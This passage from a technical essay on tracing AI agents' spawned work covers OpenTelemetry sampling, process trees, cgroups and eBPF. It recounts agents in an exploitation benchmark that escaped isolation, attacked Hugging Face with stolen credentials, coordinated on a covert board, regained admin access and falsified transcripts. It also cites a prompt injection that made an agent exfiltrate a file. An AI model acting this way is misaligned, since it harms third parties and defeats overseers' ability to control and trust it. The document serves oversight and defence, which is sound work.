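If the response arrived, the operator asks the provider to cancel `job-8842`. If it didn't, the provider may be able to find the job from the idempotency key. Suppose script F, which has no instrumentation, also used key 17 to start a job. R's company would have no record of that job, but the provider's audit log for key 17 could show it. Revoking key 17 would prevent further calls with it, but jobs the provider has already accepted may continue.

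None of these records shows what E started. The provider may have split E into many jobs or passed part of it to a subcontractor, and a customer's audit log rarely covers such work. R's operator can ask the provider to cancel everything below E and confirm that it has stopped, but can't check the answer. The operator also can't calculate recall below E, because it doesn't know how many true descendants E has.

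### One intrusion, two investigations

These substitutes work only if the agent uses an account its company set up for it. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, and investigators had to connect the two companies' records afterwards.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether AI systems can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They also stored files using an outside company's account and used a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. An account name in a log could therefore belong to someone who knew nothing about the request.

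Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an autonomous agent system that operated through many short-lived sandboxes. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and could see what had happened to its systems, but it couldn't tell who was responsible. It didn't know which language model was involved and named no operator.

Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which explains how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox. The team identified the commands in those logs, matched them with records from the company's API, data-processing machines and affected containers, and then grouped the actions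 into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face says AI agents analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days.

The recovered actions date from 9 to 13 July. In OpenAI's chronology, the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production worker came on 11 July, so the sandbox's logs also covered two days of earlier activity. The figure of 17,600 includes only what the team could recover, and nobody has published a total.

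OpenAI, by contrast, had records of its agents' actions and reasoning but didn't know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Investigators traced this to an ExploitGym run but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

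The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside account the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

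Together, the outside account and the reference to OpenAI's server were much stronger evidence than the credentials alone. The agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. A second attacker would be unlikely to use the same outside account and also leave a reference to OpenAI's server.

By then, a week had passed since the last action that Hugging Face recovered. A shared trace ID would have made the match immediate, but an agent using stolen credentials has no reason to send one. The companies found the match through identifiers that the agents needed for their work or left behind by accident.

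The two sides' records also supported different explanations. In the timeline Schneier quotes, Hugging Face describes a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. Investigators who could read the agents' reasoning later found that hundreds had taken part, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Hugging Face's log was good evidence of what to repair, but not of how many agents there were or what they wanted.

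### Counting the agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the later investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the report. They mainly used the agents' transcripts, which contained their actions and reasoning, and an unofficial message board that the agents had created on a shared server.

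The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and no parent field connected one to another, so OpenAI found the relevant transcripts by searching the text of ExploitGym runs for the board's location on the server followed by the two letters that began each message. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is close to METR's estimate that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the board.

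The investigators then tested whether the search had missed any agents. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that the collection recorded a little over 90 percent of that activity.

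This is a practical way to estimate recall, but it needs a second record that doesn't depend on the list. It involves taking a random sample from that record and checking how much of it the list can explain. A sample of 100 messages is small. Even if the investigators had found the source of every one, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that the true share of traceable messages was above about 97 percent.

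The result also applies to messages, not agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, an average of more than 50 per participant. An agent that posted once would hardly affect the estimate, and one that only read the board could never appear in the sample. A company that wants to estimate how many agents it has missed should sample agents instead, for example by choosing runs at random from the full list of those it launched and checking whether they used the board.

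Other evidence was less complete. Some agents communicated through other services, although METR believes this was a small share of the total. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, one of which missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently in small tests, so an agent's own record needs checking against records the agent can't change.

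### Influence without a parent

A complete trace of the test would have recorded every agent as a child of the job that launched it. A search from that job would have found all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that used the board would make up 6 percent of the results. A search from any one agent would have found none of the others.

The agents still gave one another work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a second agent, which was working on the same task and had more budget left. The second agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed tasks on to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from the second agent, directly or through others. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.

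This differs from the delegation that agent platforms record. OpenAI trains its models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Instrumentation in such a tool could record every handoff. Messages on the improvised board were entries on a server that the agents used for another purpose, so instrumentation would have recorded them only as ordinary requests to that server.

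METR recovered many of these connections by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. If agent X's transcript contains the action that wrote a message, and the same message appears later in agent Y's transcript, X may have influenced Y. Y may also have ignored the message, so an investigator has to look at what Y did next. In PROV, reading a message is evidence for `wasInformedBy`. If Y then began a task because X had assigned it, `wasStartedBy` could connect X to that task, even though something else had started Y.

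Stopping the coordinator would not have stopped the agents it had influenced, because they were separate runs. Its messages would also have stayed on the board for others to read. According to OpenAI, on 19 July later agents running a different model found files left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the server.

An account or a stored message, like an entry in a job schedule, can lead to further work after its creator has stopped, so the clean-up had to cover more than running tasks. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

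OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs as a group and then blocked the test from running at all. This made sense because the runs were experiments, so halting thousands of uninvolved agents did little harm. Halting them would do more harm at a company whose customers depended on them.

OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt tests by workload type, agent type or test task. An operator wouldn't need to know which agents had influenced which, but would have to choose the right group to halt. In July, choosing all ExploitGym runs would have covered both models involved, while choosing only the internal research model would have missed the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which METR estimates were about 5 percent of those in the attack.

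## Sampling, deletion and late reporting

Even if a company passes trace context through every queue and saves an identifier for every outside call, an operator may find nothing below R. The tracing system may have kept only one trace in ten, lost spans on the way to storage, or deleted them before anyone looked.

### Deciding at the start

Most companies that sample use *head sampling*, in which the program that starts a trace decides, before any work happens, whether to record it. The decision travels in the last field of the `traceparent` header, where 01 means sampled and 00 means not sampled.

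According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, a program with default settings records every trace it starts and follows its caller's decision on whether to record any other trace. A company that keeps these defaults can still lose an agent's trace. Suppose a request to a website started R, and the website samples 1 request in 100. R's software copies the website's decision, so it records nothing about R's run in 99 cases out of 100.

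*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, kept 0.1 percent of traces by default and that some production systems kept as little as 0.001 percent.

Sampling discards spans but not identifiers. OpenTelemetry generates a span ID for every operation, sampled or not, partly so that logs can refer to it. R's descendants still receive R's trace ID, so an investigator can search their logs for it.

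The sampling function can base its decision on the new span's name, its initial attributes and links, and the current context, which may include baggage. A company could therefore keep every trace whose baggage contains a root agent's identifier and 10 percent of the rest. Every program that starts a trace, including C's worker, would need this rule and would have to receive the baggage.

### Deciding afterwards

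In *tail sampling*, programs record every trace and send all of it to a collector, which selects what to store after the spans have arrived, so it can keep the traces that contain errors or long delays. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, tail sampling with OpenTelemetry could halve an application's throughput and send up to 200 megabytes per second from each machine. Even under ideal conditions, it needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1 percent.

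For agents, timing is as much of a problem as expense. Tail samplers typically wait about ten seconds for a trace's spans, whereas R works for several days. The usual rules keep traces with errors or slow calls, but a harmful agent's calls may be quick and successful. A company could add a rule that keeps every trace with an `invoke_agent` span, but if C starts its own trace, that trace has no such span. Large installations also divide traces between collectors by trace ID, so the collector holding C's trace can't easily check what happened to A's.

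### Using the trace ID as a random number

If every program made its own random choice, few traces would be complete. *Consistent probability sampling* uses the trace ID as a random number that all the programs share. Under the rule in OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a program reads the last 14 hexadecimal digits of the trace ID, which are 56 bits, as a number between 0 and 2⁵⁶ − 1. To keep traces with probability *p*, it calculates a threshold:

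threshold = (1 − *p*) × 2⁵⁶

It keeps the trace if the number is at least as large as the threshold. For the trace ID in W3C's example header:

```
trace ID                        0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c
last 14 digits                  48eb211c80319c    28.5% of 2^56
threshold for keeping 75%       40000000000000    25%      keep
threshold for keeping 10%       e6666666666666    90%      discard
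```

Every program that keeps 10 percent of traces discards this one, without having to consult the others.

Programs can also use different rates. In an OpenTelemetry example, a website's front end keeps all its traces, its storage service keeps 10 percent and its cache keeps 0.1 percent. If the services chose independently, all three would keep the same trace once in 10,000. With a shared number, all three keep the same trace once in 1,000, because the other two keep every trace that the cache keeps. The lowest rate still limits how many traces are complete. If B had the lowest rate in R's tree, many stored traces would contain R and E but not B.

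OpenTelemetry's first stable specification left this method unfinished because its developers couldn't agree on which bits of a trace ID were random. Level 2 of W3C's Trace Context resolved this with a flag that marks the last 56 bits as random, and OpenTelemetry announced in 2025 that it would build on this.

The changeover is still under way. The new sampler has the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry has told developers not to change or remove the old one until at least 1 January 2027. Versions of the old sampler in different programming languages may make different sampling decisions about the same trace, so OpenTelemetry recommends using it only in the program that starts a trace. Software that supports only Level 1 does not pass on the new flag.

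### Chains of linked traces

Linked traces have different trace IDs, so the shared number doesn't coordinate decisions between them. If a company keeps each trace with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain that crosses *k* traces survives intact with probability *p*ᵏ:

| Share of traces kept | One trace | Two linked traces | Three linked traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
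| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Suppose C and D each start a new trace. R's tree then covers three traces, and at a sampling rate of 10 percent the chance of keeping all three is one in 1,000. To have a 95 percent chance of keeping all three, the company would have to keep over 98 percent of its traces. Platforms that make one trace per turn have the same problem within a single agent's run. At 10 percent, a run of 20 turns leaves two turns in the store on average.

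OpenTelemetry does have a way for linked traces to share a decision. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* defines an explicit randomness value called `rv`, which samplers use in place of the trace ID's last digits:

`tracestate: ot=rv:6e6d1a75832a2f`

This value is 43.1 percent of 2⁵⁶, so the tracing system keeps the trace at any sampling rate of 56.9 percent or higher. If the traces of R, C and D all start with the same value and have the same sampling rate, the system keeps all three or none. OpenTelemetry lists this as one use of `rv`. At a sampling rate of 10 percent, sharing the value raises the chance of an intact chain from 0.1 to 10 percent. If the rates differ, the chance equals the lowest rate.

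Expected recall improves much less. With independent decisions and a 10 percent sampling rate, a search from R has an expected recall of 7.6 percent, even if nothing else goes wrong. Sharing a decision raises this only to 10 percent, because R's own trace still has a 90 percent chance of being missing.

There are also practical obstacles. OpenTelemetry doesn't allow instrumentation libraries to write to OpenTelemetry's own `tracestate` entry, so the company's code has to copy `rv` from A's message into C's new trace. The old sampler bases its decision on the trace ID and ignores `rv`. C's batch also comes from two agents with different `rv` values, but C's trace can have only one.

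A custom sampler can avoid the problem with batches by checking C's links, if the worker adds them when it creates the span. Each link includes the sampled flag of the message it refers to, so the sampler can keep C's trace if either agent's trace was sampled. At a 10 percent sampling rate, this keeps 19 percent of such batches. Statistics that assume a 10 percent rate would then count these batches almost twice.

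### Full buffers and size limits

Spans from a sampled trace can still fail to reach the store. By default, OpenTelemetry holds up to 2,048 finished spans in a queue and sends up to 512 at a time, normally at least every five seconds. When the queue is full, OpenTelemetry drops any new spans. One attempt to send a batch can take up to 30 seconds, so if the store stops responding for that long, a program that finishes more than about 70 spans a second will probably lose some. An agent that starts many subagents at once is more likely to fill the queue, so the records of the largest groups of new tasks are the most likely to have gaps.

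OpenTelemetry's Go SDK has a setting called `BlockOnQueueFull`, described on pkg.go.dev, that makes the program wait for space when its queue of trace records is full. This slows the agent down but preserves the records.

Zhang and colleagues found that some commercial tail-sampling services started dropping spans or switched to head sampling at fairly low volumes, in one case below 34 spans a second per machine.

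A span can also lose some of its contents, because by default it can hold only 128 links. If C's worker took a batch of 200 messages, its span could lose 72 links, possibly including all three to A. OpenTelemetry recommends writing a warning to the program's log when this happens, so the log may be the only sign that C had other causes.

### How incomplete production traces have been

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analysed 6.5 million traces that Meta recorded on 21 December 2022. Many call paths ended early because of rate limits, dropped records or services without instrumentation. The caller's record often showed that it had made a call, but not what happened next.

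Deep paths were affected most. In traces of a service that ranks items such as posts, 80 percent of the paths that reached the third level (C, E, F and H in R's tree) broke off there. Most of the ranking service's traces were too shallow to be affected, but an agent that delegates to subagents can easily produce deeper ones. Meta also sampled the ranking service separately from the notification requests that sometimes called it. Both sampling rates were low, so the store rarely contained both parts of the same request.

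The other study, by Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, examined traces that the Chinese company Alibaba had published for researchers:

| | 2021 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Traces missing a call in the middle of a path | 35.23% | 11.42% |
| Fully connected traces | 58.32% | 86.42% |
| Fully connected traces after repair | 83.82% | 98.6% |

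The repairs were possible because Alibaba gives each call an identifier that includes its whole path. If the store has calls 0.2 and 0.2.1.1, there must have been a call 0.2.1 between them. An agent system that carried the full path in baggage could repair its records in the same way. However, this method can't detect a missing call at the end of a path, such as D or G in R's tree, because no later call includes its identifier.

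*Backstitch* is newer, but its figures for TikTok and ByteDance count calls that lost their context, not spans that disappeared.

### Tasks that are still running

OpenTelemetry's standard components send only finished spans to the store, but an operator who wants to stop R needs to find the tasks that haven't ended.

If the operator searches while R is waiting for A and B, the spans for both subagents and for the tool calls that started them are still open, so they aren't in the store. A search that follows parent fields and links down from R therefore finds R's finished model calls but none of its eight descendants. Script F may have finished and sent its span, but the search can't reach F without B's span.

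A search by trace ID does find the finished spans below A and B. An unmatched parent identifier in these spans may mean that the parent is still running. A task that has just started and has no finished children does not appear in the search.

Flushing the queue before a shutdown sends the finished spans waiting in it, but not the open ones. If a program crashes, its open spans never end. OpenTelemetry's software for Erlang periodically looks for spans older than a set age and drops or ends them. If agents run for days, this could remove the span of a live task or make the task look finished, so the age limit should be longer than the longest expected run.

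A long pause can also split a trace even when all its records reach the store. The system at Meta that Huye and colleagues studied kept adding records to a trace until none had arrived for a fixed period. It put any later records in a separate group and used only the first group for its analysis. If an agent waited overnight for an answer, its trace could be split this way.

### Records that expire

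Tracing systems delete old data to save space. Meta kept its traces for 30 days. With the same retention window, the delayed job D would never appear in a search from R:

| Day | What happens | Spans in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C schedules D | C, but not D |
| 30 | the store deletes C's span | neither |
| 45 | D runs | D, but not C |
| 75 | the store deletes D's span | neither |

If a task starts *d* days after its parent finishes and the store keeps spans for *w* days, both spans are available for roughly *w* − *d* days. With a 30-day window, a ten-day delay leaves about 20 days in which to find the connection. If the delay is longer than the window, the two spans are never in the store at the same time, so no search can connect them, even with perfect instrumentation and no sampling.

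Extending the window to 60 days would give an operator about two weeks to connect C and D. But whoever schedules a job can choose a longer delay, so no fixed window covers every case. Workflow engines also delete their histories after a set period.

If D's row in the job table included a root identifier, the company could still connect D to R on day 45, after C's span had been deleted. To find out what R was, the company would also need a separate list of agent runs, kept for longer than its traces.

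Small records take up little storage, so they can be kept for a long time. At Meta, 30 days of traces took up 13.1 petabytes. According to Huye and colleagues, 22 months of the company's daily records of which services existed and which communicated with each other took up only 17 megabytes.

### Collecting traces after something goes wrong

Hindsight, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, delays the sampling decision without sending every span to a collector. They call its method *retroactive sampling*:

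1. Each machine writes trace data for every request to its own memory and sends nothing to the store.
2. When a request arrives, the machine also saves a *breadcrumb*, the address of the machine it came from.
3. If a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusual delay, it sends out a trigger containing the trace ID.
4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine and asks each one to send its part of the trace to the store.

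Tracing every request with Hindsight changed the application's speed and throughput by less than 3.5 percent. Following the breadcrumbs took only a few milliseconds. A trigger can also name related traces, so the system could collect A's and C's traces together even though they have different IDs.

The drawback for agents is that each machine eventually overwrites its oldest data, and Hindsight is designed on the assumption that this may happen after only tens of seconds. If R's use of an unfamiliar password was the trigger, Hindsight could save the events just before it, but an operator who became suspicious of R the next day would be too late to save them. Breadcrumbs are much smaller than the rest of the trace data, however, so a company could keep similar records for months.

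### Keeping only the record of who started what

A company could sample its detailed traces as usual but keep a short "started by" record for every task. For each task, the record might contain:

| Field | Size |
|---|---|
| trace ID and span ID of the new task | 24 bytes |
| trace ID and span ID of the task that started it | 24 bytes |
| root agent's identifier | 16 bytes |
| start time | 8 bytes |
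| identifiers needed to stop the task | about 60 bytes |

C would need one record for each message in its batch.

OpenTelemetry already has the components to record which agent started a task, even when the task's span isn't sampled. The `AlwaysRecord` sampler makes unsampled spans available to code inside the program without sending them to the store. Developers can also add a function, `OnStart`, that runs as soon as a span starts and receives the parent span's context. This function could write the "started by" record while the task is still running. It should ignore spans that don't start a task, such as those for model calls and database queries.

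`OnStart` mustn't block the program, so it has to put the record in a buffer, which could fill up or be lost in a crash. For tools that start agents or jobs, it would be safer to save the record in a database first and start the task only if that succeeds, but then agents can't start anything while the database is down. B's program would write the record for E, because the outside company won't run this code. A delayed job's record should exist as soon as the job is scheduled, so that an operator can find D on day 0.

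The storage cost depends on how many tasks the agents start. As an illustration, suppose that a company's agents start a million tasks a day, that each task produces 50 spans of one kilobyte, and that a "started by" record takes up 400 bytes including its index:

| What the company keeps | Per day | Total stored |
|---|---|---|
| all spans for 30 days | 50 GB | 1,500 GB |
| 10% of spans for 30 days | 5 GB | 150 GB |
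| every "started by" record for a year | 0.4 GB | 146 GB |

On these assumptions, a year of complete lineage takes up about as much space as a month of sampled traces and adds 8 percent to the data the company stores each day. If the spans include prompts and model responses, they will be much larger, so lineage will add a smaller percentage.

`AlwaysRecord` also uses extra computing time, because it makes every program collect details for spans that the program will then discard. Hindsight's results suggest that this overhead can be low, but its developers used a library designed for speed, so a company using ordinary instrumentation should measure the overhead on its own programs before adopting `AlwaysRecord`.

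## Code that agents write and run

A "started by" record exists only if a program writes it when a task starts. When agent B starts script F with a tool call, the tool can write that record. But F is a few lines of code that B's model has just written, and none of them records that F started G.

The trace records all of F's work as one span, `execute_tool run_command`. During that span, F may start other processes, schedule a job, deploy a service with a cloud provider or send its own requests to a language model. If F sends those requests in a loop and carries out whatever actions the model outputs, F is itself an agent, although the trace has no `invoke_agent` span for it.

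Agents do much of their work by writing and running code. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software tasks, using two language models. Shell commands accounted for 98.8 percent of tool time with one model and 80.6 percent with the other. The tool's name was a poor guide to what a command did. For example, peak memory use differed by a factor of 13.7 between commands run through the same shell tool.

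### Trace context in environment variables

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that instrumenting an agent doesn't instrument the child processes, generated scripts or compiled programs it starts. Supplying the instrumentation from outside is safer than telling the model to add tracing to every script it writes, which would make the record depend on the code it is supposed to record. Java and Node.js, for instance, can load extra code named in an environment variable, so a company can attach a tracing library to any Java or Node.js program an agent writes. Bash scripts and many compiled programs on Linux can load extra code in a similar way, but the company would need a tracing library written for them.

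Environment variables can also carry the trace context, because a new process normally receives a copy of its parent's variables. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* specifies how to do this for command-line tools, batch jobs and other programs that start each other without a network request. The specification is a release candidate, the last stage before "Stable". For F, it works like this:

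1. B's tool copies its own environment variables and writes the context of the current tool span into the copy.
2. The tool starts F with that copy.
3. F reads the context as it starts and creates a span with the tool span as its parent.

F's environment would then contain, for example:

```
TRACEPARENT=00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-c2f1a9d04b7e3358-01
BAGGAGE=root=5e0c7d1fb3a94826a1d07c9e42f8b635
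```

The environment variable names have to be in capitals. If a homemade tool sets `traceparent` instead of `TRACEPARENT`, a program on Linux that follows the specification won't find it. The same tool may work on Windows, which ignores case in these names. A tool that starts several scripts in parallel needs a separate copy of the environment for each, or one script could start with another's context.

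OpenTelemetry's libraries don't start processes, so step 1 happens only if the tool's developers have written code for it. Claude Code does this for its shell commands. According to Anthropic, its Agent SDK does the same for the Claude Code process it starts, adding `TRACEPARENT` and `TRACESTATE` to that process's environment if the application calls the SDK while one of its own spans is active. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes how the equivalent SDK for GitHub Copilot can send the identifiers in the messages that the application exchanges with the Copilot program. That connects the application to the agent, but the agent's scripts still need the context in their own environment.

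Step 3 is the least likely to happen with generated code. F inherits the variable even if it never uses it. In the Haskell library documented in Hackage's *OpenTelemetry.Context.Environment*, for example, a child program must call a function at start-up to read the context, and a short script written for one job is unlikely to do so. F also needs the address of the trace store, which Claude Code doesn't pass on, so B would have to include it in the command that runs F.

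### Searching for a process by its environment

The variable is useful even if no program reads it. F passes its environment to G, so G also holds the context of B's tool span. If G created spans, their parent would be the tool span, so G would still be connected to B even though F would be missing from the trace.

If G creates no spans, an operator can search for the identifier directly. Linux lets an administrator read the environment that each running process started with:

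`grep -l 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c /proc/[0-9]*/environ`

This command lists the running processes on one machine that started with R's trace ID. OpenTelemetry considers this visibility a security risk and advises against putting sensitive information in these variables, but a random identifier isn't sensitive in the way a password is. If R's platform starts a new trace for every turn, the operator should search for the root identifier instead, and the company should check that its agent tools pass on `BAGGAGE` as well as `TRACEPARENT`.

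The search would find G but not F, which has already finished. It would also miss containers, which have their own environment variables, and processes started with a cleaned environment, for example by some commands that switch to another user.

It can also return unrelated work. Some build tools keep a server running to make later builds faster. If F was the first program to use such a tool, the server keeps R's identifier for as long as it runs, even when it builds other people's software.

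### Process trees and control groups

Linux gives every process a number and stores the number of its parent. While F is running, an operator can follow these numbers from G up to B. When F exits, Linux gives G a new parent, usually the first process on the machine or another process assigned to adopt orphans:

```
While F runs:            After F exits:

B                        B
└─ shell
   └─ F                  systemd
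      └─ G               └─ G
```

G now looks like a background service unrelated to B. This can also cause errors in monitoring tools. Cui and colleagues report that their monitoring tool occasionally names the adopting process, such as systemd, instead of the process that started the child.

A log that records each process as it starts preserves the identity of the process's original parent. The log should store the start time along with the process ID, because Linux reuses IDs and an earlier process's history could otherwise be attributed to a later one with the same ID.

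When F exits, G gets a new parent but stays in the same *control group*, so this link between them doesn't depend on a log. Control groups are sets of processes that Linux uses mainly to limit memory and processor time. A new process starts in its parent's group and stays there unless something moves it, according to a Red Hat guide hosted by Linuxtopia. The program systemd, which manages background services on most Linux machines, relies on this to track services and user sessions, as *CGROUPS(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual notes.

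AgentCgroup gives every shell command an agent runs its own group. A small wrapper takes the place of the shell, creates a group, moves the command into it and removes the group when the command ends. Zheng and colleagues designed this to control how much memory each tool call uses, and it requires no change to the agent framework. The same arrangement would work for lineage. On B's machine, the groups could look like this after F has exited:

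```
agents/root-R/B/            B
agents/root-R/B/tool-17/    G
```

Linux won't remove a group that contains a running process. If the wrapper fails to remove `tool-17` after F ends, F has left something running. B's tool span should record the machine's name and the group's path, so that an operator who finds the span can locate G.

An operator can also stop the whole group at once. In Linux, `cgroup.freeze` pauses all processes in a group and in the groups below it, and `cgroup.kill` ends them all, including any that start while the kill is in progress. An operator who kills processes one at a time from a list can miss one that started after the list was made. Freezing the group first makes sense because no new processes can then appear while the operator checks what is in the group and what it has already sent elsewhere.

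Control groups have two weaknesses as lineage records. They show that F and G came from the same tool call, but not that F started G, though this rarely matters for a shutdown. More seriously, a group contains only processes that its own members started. If F uses systemd or a container service to run a program, that service starts the program, usually in a different group. If F uses a build server that was already running, the build also takes place outside F's group.

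A command's parent process also doesn't identify which agent ran it when agents share a process. A runs inside R's process, so commands from either agent have the same parent. The wrapper would have to get the calling agent's identity from the agent framework and include it in the group's name.

### Recording events in the kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles every process start, file access and network connection. Linux's eBPF mechanism lets administrators attach small programs to these events. The kernel checks each program for safety before running it. Because eBPF works outside the agent, it doesn't rely on F or G to report these events.

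Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF to connect what a model tells an agent to do with what then happens on the machine. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model inside the encryption library, where they are still plain text.
2. It records process starts, file accesses and network connections by the agent and its descendants, and discards other programs' events.
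3. It links an action to a model response if the evidence fits. The evidence is that the process descends from the agent, that it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and that a detail from the response, such as a filename, appears in the action.
4. A second language model reads the linked events and looks for anything suspicious.

Suppose the model's response contains an instruction for B to run `report.py`, and F starts 80 milliseconds later with that filename in its command. All three kinds of evidence agree. AgentSight also records F starting G, so the connection remains on record after F exits. If G contacts an outside server an hour later, the process tree still leads to B, but timing no longer helps identify which of B's model responses was responsible.

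AgentSight slowed three programming jobs by 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4 percent, an average of 2.9 percent, but each job was run only three times. In one case study, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced the 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In another case study, AgentSight monitored six coding agents on the same project and found that some were holding each other up by locking files. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong response, and that error rate would matter more for a lineage record than the slowdown.

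### Following work through files

AgentSight's method fails for scheduled jobs. Suppose F adds an entry to cron, the standard Linux scheduler, and the job runs an hour later. Cron starts the job, so it is outside B's process tree, and an hour is far beyond the time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem by attaching labels to files as well as processes.

AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a number and labels the agent's process with it. Child processes inherit the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. In the cron example, F's label passes to the schedule file and to the script that the entry names. When cron reads the schedule file and runs the script, the new process gets the label. Bao and colleagues tested a case like this and traced the scheduled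 job to the model exchange that had produced its script. AgentLoupe slowed three programming jobs by 4.5 to 8 percent. On the same jobs, AgentSight's slowdown again averaged 2.9 percent.

Agent-Warden uses similar labels but doesn't read the model's messages. In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. The agent's application trace, recorded with Langfuse, ended before the monitoring program read the file. Agent-Warden recorded the rest of the path in all 120 runs. Those runs repeated one prepared scenario, so they don't show how well the labels work on an agent's ordinary tasks.

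The example also shows why labels are a poor way to decide which processes to stop. The agent didn't start the monitoring program, which only read a file the agent had written. In PROV, this connection is `wasInformedBy`. The cron job is much more plausibly a descendant, yet both get the same kind of label. If a backup program copied everything F had written, it would get a label too, and stopping every labelled process would stop the backup. Agent-Warden also labels a parent when a labelled child exits, which spreads labels further.

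AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by giving an agent a new label that refers to the old one whenever the agent receives a new prompt. Bao and colleagues warn that labels could still spread too far, and they haven't measured how many connections AgentLoupe falsely records or misses.

Labels also can't separate some work that passes through files. The delayed job D is a row in a database, and the database server writes every company job to the same files, so a label on those files would connect R either to all the jobs or to none in particular. Agent-Warden's labels are also lost when the machine restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory, so they might not last the 45 days until D runs.

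### Reported and observed actions

Agent traces and operating-system records are different kinds of evidence. A span for `run_command` shows that the agent framework reported running a command, while a process record shows that the machine ran something. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that puts both into one graph without treating them as equivalent.

The two records can disagree. An agent can report a command that never started, or a hook in its framework can supply a file's contents without any program having read the file. A process can also do things that no agent reported, as G does. Matching the records by time alone is risky when several agents are active, because it could attribute one agent's process to another.

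ExecWeave can link a reported command to an observed process, but only under a strict rule:

1. It starts looking when the agent reports the command. By default, it stops after three seconds, or sooner if the tool call finishes or the agent reports another command.
2. It collects every process that started in that time and has a matching program name, the same beginning to its command line, or the same arguments.
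3. If exactly one process matches, it adds a link. If none or several match, it adds nothing.

The link is marked both as inferred and as not proving cause. ExecWeave calculates a score for each link but never uses the score to choose between two candidates.

With F, the path from B to G would have two parts:

```
run_command  ──inferred──>  F  ──observed──>  G
```

ExecWeave grades evidence from A to D, with U for unclassified. The observed step could get an A if the system recorded F's request to the kernel to start G. The inferred step gets a D. A conclusion that depends on both gets the lower grade, so "B started G" would get a D even though one of the two steps was observed. That seems right to me. An operator who has frozen G can check a D-grade connection before killing anything, and nobody should assign blame based on one.

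The rule depends on ExecWeave having seen all the candidates. Its standard collector, which works on Windows, macOS and Linux, takes a list of running processes at regular intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two lists. Wong and Chen measured this on Linux with child processes of different lengths, 30 times for each combination. If a process lasts *L* milliseconds and the collector looks every *I* milliseconds, the chance of catching it should be about *L*/*I*, up to a maximum of 100 percent:

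| Requested length | Median measured length | Polling interval | Expected from *L*/*I* | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 |
| 50 ms | 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| 250 ms | 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| 500 ms | 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 |

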